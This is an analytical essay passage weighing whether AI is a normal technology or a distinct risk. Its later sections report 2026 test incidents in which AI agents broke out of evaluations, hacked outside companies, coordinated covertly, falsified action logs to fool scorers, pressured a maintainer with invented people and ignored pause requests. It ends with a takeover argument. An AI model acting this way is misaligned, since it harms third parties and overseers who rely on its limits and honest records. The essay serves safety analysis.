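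### Nuclear power and the cost of caution

Hansen and Tickner think false alarms usually do less damage than missed warnings because regulators can correct them quickly. Nuclear power is the most important disputed example. The risk analyst John Graham argued that precaution halted the construction of new American reactors after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and left the country deeply dependent on fossil fuels. Smoke from coal, one of those fuels, kills people every year even without an accident.

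Hansen and Tickner reply that the industry was already in decline for economic reasons. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled another nine. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had forecast. Investors also had reason to worry about waste and accidents, as Chernobyl and Fukushima later confirmed. Fear after 1979 therefore does not explain the whole decline. But this does not show that caution was harmless, because safety rules and delays can make reactors more expensive, and Hansen and Tickner do not estimate how many people died from the pollution of the coal plants that ran instead.

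The answer depends heavily on how much of the decline was due to excessive caution. Suppose that without the decline, utilities would have built 100 more reactors, each replacing 8 terawatt-hours of coal power a year, and that coal kills ten people per terawatt-hour. Those reactors would then have prevented 8,000 deaths a year. If excessive caution stopped a quarter of them from being built, it was responsible for 2,000 of those deaths each year, and if it stopped one in a hundred, it was responsible for 80. These numbers are invented, but the actual share is uncertain, and the same uncertainty would affect any attempt to count the people harmed by delaying a useful AI system.

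Faster adoption makes it more harmful to overlook a real risk. PreventionWeb, summarizing the agency's second volume, notes that people around the world now take up technologies more quickly, so risks can spread before anyone understands them. It also mentions five cases in that volume where a quick response to early warnings proved beneficial.

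## The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have worked out the comparison with electricity in the most detail. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, uses "normal" to describe today's AI, to predict how it will develop and to recommend how people should treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They present this as the median outcome, without claiming certainty.

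The word "normal" has caused confusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that it does not mean mundane, and that they expect AI to have profound effects. It also doesn't mean predictable. Few people foresaw "AI psychosis", the delusions that some users develop with encouragement from a flattering chatbot, and the election manipulation that many expected has not happened. Nor does it mean that AI will stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its capabilities advance quickly, so they found it strange that interest in their essay surged when GPT-5 disappointed users in 2025.

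Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that a long chain of causes connects a more capable AI system to any effect on society. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so people can intervene at many points. They admit that the thesis seems almost tautological to readers who already think this way, but they also make the more substantive claim that the chain is slow and that people can control it.

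### Invention, innovation and diffusion

They divide the chain into stages. Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, illustrates them with legal research:

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| **Invention** | A developer trains a better language model | Computing costs; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| **Innovation** | A company builds a legal research tool on the model | Testing in real conditions; know-how that nobody has written down |
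| **Diffusion** | Law firms adopt the tool widely | Habits, training, office routines, regulation |

A model can improve overnight, but putting it to use takes longer, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors having already spotted the sepsis. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. They found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

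A technology can spread slowly even when it works well. Electricity did little for measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings, their workflow and the way they hired and trained people.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, replies to each step of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. It argues that they looked at the most cautious adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis program while its doctors type their treatment plans into ChatGPT on their own initiative. The reply cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

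Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a tool has not diffused just because people have access to it or have tried it. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but the uses counted included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The surveys evidently asked different questions, and none of these figures shows how often AI changed a doctor's decision.

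AI use is also low when measured in hours. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. The AI Futures Project objects that time is a poor measure of importance. Several chatbots, when asked for a tariff policy, recommended much the same formula that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. The government denies using AI for this, but if an official did, they would have needed only one session.

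Both sides are partly right because they measure different things. National output depends on what millions of firms do, so slow adopters hold the average down, but a single reckless adopter can do serious harm even when everyone else is cautious.

Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the AI Futures Project about how fast a system can learn. They point out that the program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades because they had to learn on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so a better learner would need far less practice. But proving that a car drives safely is harder than teaching it to drive. Roughly 1.3 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a company would need about 230 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that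 its cars' death rate was no higher. A faster learner would still need those miles to prove its safety, though a government could choose not to require proof.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters rather than intelligence. Many people who fear advanced AI picture intelligence as a scale with mice near the bottom, humans further up and future machines far above, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this scale is badly defined. People today have bodies and brains much like those of their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools, and AI adds to those tools.

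Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing. They argue that greater capability leads to a loss of control only if it first leads to greater power, and that people can keep a system from gaining that power by limiting what it may do and what resources it can reach. Those who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, doubt that anyone could restrain such a system, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals.

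AI Futures Project responds to the point about definitions by arguing that an ability can have many dimensions and still differ enormously between two creatures. It may be pointless to ask whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but both were clearly cleverer than a tree shrew, and nobody could predict much about either man without knowing that.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI cannot be more intelligent in any useful sense than people working with the help of AI. This risks being true by definition, since every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the team, even if the people contribute nothing. In chess, teams of humans and computers could still outplay computers alone for some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but by the mid-2010s the human partner added almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but expect few other real-world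 tasks to go the same way, because speed of calculation matters less in most of them. The disagreement therefore depends on how many important tasks resemble chess, which neither side can settle by definition.

### How people would keep control

Because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain controllable, they treat accidents much as engineers treat accidents with other machines. A person who had to approve every action would soon approve them without checking, so they recommend methods between that extreme and full trust in the machine. A company can audit a system before using it, monitor it for unusual behaviour and give it only the access its task requires. It can also make actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop everything when a measurement passes a set limit. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that this kind of supervision will make up a growing share of human work.

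"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that companies will keep AI under control mainly because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. Its best example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit.

These are only a few companies, and anyone can see which car was in a crash. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media went differently because harm was hard to trace to a particular product, and that some uses of AI will be more like social media. Market pressure can fail even when the fault is obvious. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. AI Futures Project notes that the company took it down only briefly, and that millions of people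 went back to using it for factual questions.

Control also becomes harder if the system itself works against it. The AI Futures Project cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will stop ordinary criminals but not Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Spy agencies therefore also check that their own staff are not working for the enemy. The equivalent for AI is *alignment*, which means making a system's aims match those of the people responsible for it. The group values control as a way to gain time while AI is near human level but doubts that it will work indefinitely. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that control without alignment is possible and doesn't seem particularly hard. More recently, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a milder position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where they count alignment as one part of a broad portfolio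 of defences.

Their original essay leaves out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. The AI Futures Project points out that this is a large gap, because armed forces have strong reasons to deploy systems before rivals do and the American military buys its most advanced AI from the same companies that serve civilians.

### Misuse and the balance between attack and defence

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan separated two arguments that readers had often treated as one. They expect AI to affect jobs and output gradually because it diffuses slowly. Their argument about misuse rests instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, since an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt it.

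Slow diffusion can make misuse more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run the same faulty software, and a new AI model finds the flaw. The hospitals install the fix at a steady rate over 60 days, but a criminal using the same model is ready to attack after three days, when 950 hospitals are still exposed. If the hospitals had received the model 30 days before the criminal, 450 would still be exposed when the criminal was ready.

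Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in most cases, because defenders can search their own systems for flaws first. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. Kapoor and Narayanan put less trust in training models to refuse harmful requests, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the email is meant for advertising or fraud. Spam filters, secure browsers and staff training work no matter who or what wrote the email. For biological weapons, they would restrict dangerous materials and equipment, because information about such weapons is already available online. Critics answer that AI might go beyond supplying information and guide an unskilled person through the work.

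All this relies on *resilience*, a society's capacity to absorb and limit harm, but evidence from Narayanan and Kapoor's own newsletter is discouraging. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* describes a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The report estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries, or very roughly $8 billion to $16 billion worldwide. Governments did not implement most of the recommendations expert panels had made since 2009, and even since Covid-19 they have funded only a fraction of what is needed. If resilience is the main defence and governments will not pay for it, misuse may be a familiar kind of risk and still be badly managed.

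### Misaligned systems and harm inside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor use "misalignment" to mean that an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a machine that much power. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a factory.

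Giving a system more access in stages works if its failures are visible. A system that behaved well only during testing would pass each stage and gain more access. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and rely on outside safeguards if both fail. How well this would work against a very capable system is uncertain, since they admit that the benefit of inspecting a model depends on how much developers invest in the techniques for doing so.

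They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements removed the doubt. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement could settle whether it will happen. (Their wider objection to extinction probabilities, which they restated in 2026 in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, is a separate argument.)

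AI Futures Project rejects the distinction. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of one before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. Nobody can be sure that AI will erode social trust either, yet Narayanan and Kapoor take that risk very seriously. In early March 2020, some commentators played down the risk of a Covid-19 pandemic because it rested on unproven assumptions. The comparison is a little unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want more research on AI risks and better defences in the meantime, but it shows that calling a risk speculative doesn't justify waiting to act.

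A more basic objection is that harm could begin before AI starts to diffuse. AI companies are the first to use their own models, and the usual obstacles to adoption hardly apply to them because they know how to use the models and face little regulation. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that AI would probably start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems could help their owners overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

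Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so a better design would not remove them. For example, a model can't get the results of a five-year drug trial by redesigning itself. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this kind of self-improvement.

In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Slow diffusion gave Hugging Face no protection, because no hospital or law firm had to adopt the agents before they could break in. This is true even if one defends the thesis by calling the test a deployment, since the agents reached the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

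### The predictions so far

The economic predictions have held up fairly well. According to the May 2026 essay, Thompson accepts that American growth has been average and unemployment below 5%, and that employment and wages have risen even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. The thesis also predicts the gap that Demirer and colleagues found between growth in code and growth in software releases. Radiology fits the thesis too. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists.

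The number of users may also be growing more slowly than the publicity suggests. The consumer-surplus estimate for March 2026 assumed 115 million American users. That is a little over 40% of adults, close to the share found in August 2024. But the two surveys may define use differently, and neither figure shows how much more each person now uses AI.

None of this refutes the AI Futures Project's forecast, which expects the transformation to come after AI companies have automated their own research and so is also compatible with ordinary employment figures until then. Narayanan and Kapoor, when asked what the world would look like in 2027, said it would be much like 2025. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expects the transformation to take decades. The next few years will therefore test the two views better than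 2026 has.

Evidence about automated research is mixed. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has reportedly written about 90% of its own code. But *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists an August 2026 essay on two case studies in which AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. The agents handled all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. The essay covers only two cases, and companies have since released stronger models.

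Narayanan and Kapoor also made two specific predictions about capability. One was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They argued that most of the remaining error in human forecasts is already due to chance. By 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that language models were ahead of the median member of the public and about 20% behind superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. It projected that models would match superforecasters by mid-2027. That would not refute the prediction, but if models kept improving afterward, it would be hard to argue that humans had been near the limit.

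The other prediction was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In a controlled study published in 2025, GPT-4, an older model, was more persuasive than human debaters most of the time when it had personal details about its opponents. This shows that ordinary debaters are not near the limit of persuasion, but it doesn't settle the prediction, because people lose nothing by changing an opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that even giving a £20 bonus to charity is too small a sacrifice to count, since people often donate willingly. In a decisive experiment, researchers would have to use AI to persuade people to do themselves real damage. No ethics committee would allow that, so the prediction may never get a fair test.

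### Whether new risks resemble old ones

The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) reaches similar conclusions. Its environmental writers have spent years examining predictions that technology would cause ecological catastrophe, and they recommend tracing each predicted disaster step by step. In their experience, the new risk usually resembles an old one closely, and useful remedies are more readily available than either the alarmists or their critics suppose.

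The essay applies this argument to the Hugging Face attack. The agents used methods that human hackers have used for decades. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, and the test then gave the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured enclosure, with OpenAI's normal safeguards switched off. This explanation doesn't require the agents to have a will of their own. It is persuasive about the cause but offers limited comfort, because a developer could repeat the same mistakes with a more capable system. The essay compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits, but a failed test flight normally damages the prototype, while in this test the agents hacked an outside company.

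The Breakthrough Journal essay also argues that misalignment is an incoherent idea, because people call a model misaligned both when it obeys an order to make a bioweapon and when it disobeys an order not to hack. Narayanan and Kapoor's definition avoids this problem by treating the first case as misuse and only the second as misalignment.

Its best example of tracing a pathway is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND ruled out human extinction through nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but thought it plausible that AI could secretly manufacture enough powerful greenhouse gases to cause extinction. The essay asks why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry could not also build more warheads. This is a fair criticism of RAND's reasoning, but it does not make extinction less likely. It implies that both routes depend on whether AI could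 take over industry on that scale.

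## Features that could make advanced AI a distinct kind of risk

Whether AI could take over industry on that scale depends on features that warheads and greenhouse gases lack. People who consider advanced AI a distinct kind of risk usually name five: AI systems can pursue goals and work around safeguards, people can copy them cheaply, they develop abilities that nobody foresaw, they can speed up the development of better systems, and they may leave people unable to correct mistakes. These features make AI risk distinct only if ordinary risks, however large, lack them. Until recently there was little evidence on most of them, but in 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions) attacked real organisations during tests.

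### What happened in the tests

The tests measured how well AI models can hack. Testers gave each agent a practice target and asked it to break in and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. They switched off many of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them.

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on such tasks, intending each to work alone. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, later sent investigators to the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers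 and obtained some private data. They later gained administrator control over one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

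After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given it to them. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

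The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. They occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had not seen a clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

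### Disobedience or careless testing

One can read all this as ordinary failures of security and test design. OpenAI did not monitor these tests the way it monitored much of its other work, and it estimates that such monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal settings, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

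AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and had not told its agents to leave real people alone. Some tasks also seemed to have no permitted solution because AISI had misconfigured them. Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

On the other reading, the agents knowingly went beyond what their testers allowed. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and then carried on. One held back for this reason until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and it treated that post as permission. In four of Anthropic's six runs, the model Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and did not stop. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

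Both readings can be true. Poor test design explains how the agents were able to reach Hugging Face but not why they did, since an ordinary program with the same accidental internet connection would not have used it.

However, the incidents don't show that the agents had purposes of their own. Anthropic saw no evidence of this in its runs. OpenAI's agents drifted further. Some stopped working on their own tasks to gather access and information for the group, but the group was still trying to pass the test. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", a fitting term for a system that delivers what someone asked for by means that nobody wanted.

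### Pursuing goals and working around safeguards

Here, a system pursues a goal if it keeps changing its method until it gets a particular result, whether or not it is conscious or wants anything. Bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics are a distant precedent because they don't plan. Corporations are a closer one, since they plan ahead and hire lawyers to find gaps in the rules that restrain them. AI agents therefore differ in kind from asbestos, which pursues no goal, but may differ from corporations only in degree. Some agents refused to take part in the July attack, as employees sometimes do. One called it "clearly unethical", and others disrupted the transfer of private data.

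Safeguards are harder to rely on against an agent that pursues a goal. Suppose a computer network has 1,000 possible weak points, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being open. A random fault that strikes one of them has a 0.1% chance of getting through, while an agent that tries all of them has a 63% chance. An engineer who judged the network by its record against random faults would badly underestimate the danger from an agent.

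An essay in *Persuasion* opposing a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence rejects the idea that machines will spontaneously develop their own goals. The evidence from 2026 is consistent with that, but the agents still attacked Hugging Face while pursuing the goal they already had, which was to pass the test. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, had already argued that the danger from AI lies in indifference to people, not malevolence.

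A system that hides what it is doing would be harder still to control. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in his summary of the findings that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer. The three investigators may have missed some cases because they spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading.

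### Cheap copies that work together

A developer that has trained one model can run thousands of copies for the price of the computing. Computer worms already multiply faster than people can respond. In 1988 the Morris worm disrupted thousands of computers within about a day, commonly estimated at a tenth of the internet at the time. Copies of an advanced AI could also divide work among themselves, whereas every copy of the worm did the same thing.

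OpenAI's agents divided work among themselves. Some looked for weaknesses while others handled communication, and one agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments during the periods when it was active. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. AISI saw a looser form of cooperation, in which later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind.

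In dividing labour, the agents differ from a criminal gang only in degree, and they were not especially good at it. They blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and only a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched took part.

The bigger difference between the copies and a human group may be that the copies are more alike. If each of 700 human hackers had an independent 1% chance of warning the authorities, the chance that none of them would do so is less than 1 in 1,000. If 700 copies of a model had the same 1% chance but always made the same choice, the chance that none would warn anyone is 99%. Real agents fall between these cases, since some of them refused in July. The similarity also helps defenders, because a developer that fixes a flaw in a model fixes it in every copy the developer runs.

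### Abilities that developers do not foresee

AI developers have no theory of their systems comparable to the physics behind nuclear weapons. They train a model on a great many tasks and then test it to find out what it can do. Other technologies have also surprised their makers. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because the designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. But the designers understood the physics well enough to find the mistake and correct their calculations.

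OpenAI believes the forbidden messaging grew out of training in which it had allowed agents to work together. It later searched its records and found that such messaging had become more frequent during a training run. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes another case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. An agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that this came from training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions, which would mean that a safety measure created a new hazard.

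Some of this was foreseeable. OpenAI recalls a boat-racing program from about a decade ago that kept circling to collect points and never finished the race, so developers have long known that AI systems cheat. OpenAI and AISI were also testing for hacking ability, so finding it should not have surprised them. But AISI says it did not anticipate how extensive and severe its agents' actions would be. The difference between this and a drug with unexpected side effects is one of degree, though perhaps a large one, since each new model may bring different surprises.

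Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer could have foreseen an incident. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the security company Manifold counted 59 public cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators had not intended. The root cause was fully disclosed in only 24% of them, or about 14. Manifold works in AI security, so it benefits from concern about such incidents, but OpenAI and Anthropic also controlled most of the evidence about their own incidents.

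### AI that speeds up AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of this idea in 1965. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes Good's definition of an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design even better ones and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People now call this process recursive self-improvement.

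Technologies have long helped to improve themselves. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers use computers to design faster chips. The Persuasion essay points out that programs have been rewriting other programs for decades, and argues that virtually all processes of improvement eventually level off. AI research may do the same, depending on how much each advance speeds up the work and how much harder it makes the next advance. A simple model shows the difference:

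Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ · h / s

Suppose each doubling of AI's capability speeds up research by a factor of s, but the next doubling requires h times as much work. Each doubling then takes h/s times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, s is 1.5 and h is 1.8, the next two take 14.4 and 17.3 months, so progress slows even though AI helps with every step. If h is 1.2 instead, they take 9.6 and 7.7 months, and an endless series of doublings would fit into five years. In reality, a shortage of chips or electricity would interrupt the series, but perhaps not before AI had become far more capable.

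The evidence on AI-led research is recent and incomplete. Anthropic's warning line is the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached this line. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research.

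TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka modelleri kendi kendini daha hızlı eğitmeye başladı*, a report by the Turkish state broadcaster, gives a central figure for progress of 1.9 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, progress without it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

There are several reasons for caution. METR's estimate covers only tasks that are easy to measure. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report, including the majority of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the study and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. According to TRT Haber, some employees claimed that AI had made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR did not accept this as firm evidence. METR also found that AI could not yet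 contribute much on its own to the critical stages of training new models.

Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, thinks the doubling understates AI's effect on research work. Progress also depends on data and computing power, which AI assistance does not directly increase, so research work must have sped up by more than overall progress. For instance, if progress were proportional to the square root of research work multiplied by computing power, and computing power stayed the same, research work would have to quadruple for progress to double.

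Even so, a company that starts working twice as fast and stays at that pace has accelerated only once. An explosion requires s to stay above h through many further doublings, and one year of data can't show that it will. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, took the sceptical side in September, before METR published its estimate. In the two August case studies, agents did the engineering but not the open-ended research, which also suggests that some of the work remains hard to automate.

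Eden's analysis suggests that acceleration would become a difference of kind if it led to a discontinuity, meaning a turning point beyond which people cannot foresee events. He found that careful accounts of a technological "singularity" combine such a discontinuity with superintelligence and acceleration. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts superintelligence and acceleration but denies the discontinuity, because he sees no reason to think this step is more important than earlier leaps in complexity. On his view, AI could surpass humanity and still belong to a familiar pattern. Someone can therefore believe in superintelligence without considering AI a distinct kind of risk.

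### Losing the ability to correct mistakes

According to the Hindustan Times, a United Nations scientific panel has defined loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Markets are a partial precedent, because many people and programs trade in them and nobody controls the whole market. On 6 May 2010, American shares lost roughly $1 trillion in value within minutes, in a crash that automated trading made worse. Most prices recovered that afternoon, exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and regulators later tightened the rules for halting trading. A nuclear war or an escaped pathogen is closer to what people fear from AI, because nobody can recall a missile or a virus.

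The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. In all three sets of tests, people were slow to notice what the agents were doing. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned actions three days before anyone saw them, and OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board 11 days before a security alert led the company to investigate. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest case. The testers could stop the agents once they knew what was happening. Late detection is easier to fix than an inability to intervene, but a more capable system could use the same delay to spread beyond anyone's reach.

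IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. People can also mistake ordinary technical failures for rogue AI. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic in November, the homeland security secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligence was responsible, but investigators and the companies traced the outages to a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity.

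A permanent loss of control over AI would differ in kind from most accidents because, as with extinction, people could not recover from it. This would not make AI unique, since nuclear war might also be impossible to recover from. None of the other features alone implies a permanent loss of control, because an agent that can get round safeguards, or work with a thousand copies of itself, can still be easy to switch off.

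### The argument for existential risk

People who fear an AI takeover combine these features into an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Developers will build agents that are far better than people at planning, hacking, science and persuasion.
2. Some of those agents will pursue results that nobody responsible for them intended.
3. They will get round the safeguards, perhaps by coordinating many copies.
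4. They will gain enough control over energy, factories or weapons that people can no longer stop them. (*Least supported.*)
5. They will use that control in ways that kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity. (*Also poorly supported.*)
6. Advanced AI therefore poses an existential risk.

The July attack is direct evidence that agents can pursue results their developer did not intend. It is weaker evidence that they can defeat safeguards, because OpenAI had left several of its best ones off. Faster AI research would bring very capable agents sooner and give people less time to prepare for them, though the argument does not depend on it.

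None of the incidents comes close to AI control over energy or factories. GZERO Media complains that the argument for extinction is vague on this point. When someone challenged Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a warning about superintelligence, to be specific, he gave the examples of a new virus and a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. GZERO Media calls such events crisis risks, which could kill people but would not end civilisation. One possible reply is that a weak chess player will lose to a grandmaster even though he can't predict the winning moves. But that comparison assumes the point in dispute, because chess players have seen thousands of such games and nobody has seen an AI system defeat humanity.

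The step from control to catastrophe is also uncertain. A system indifferent to people might take the land and energy they need to live, or it might leave them alone because removing them would not help it. Experiments on present systems can't settle which a much more powerful system would do.

Small doubts about each step of an argument can add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 33% chance. At 50% each, it would have a 3% chance. Multiplying these probabilities covers only one route to catastrophe, however, so the overall chance could be higher. The Persuasion essay adds that AI might also protect humanity from other threats, such as by helping to design vaccines or deflect an asteroid, so the total risk could fall even if AI created some danger itself.

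### Collapse by accumulation

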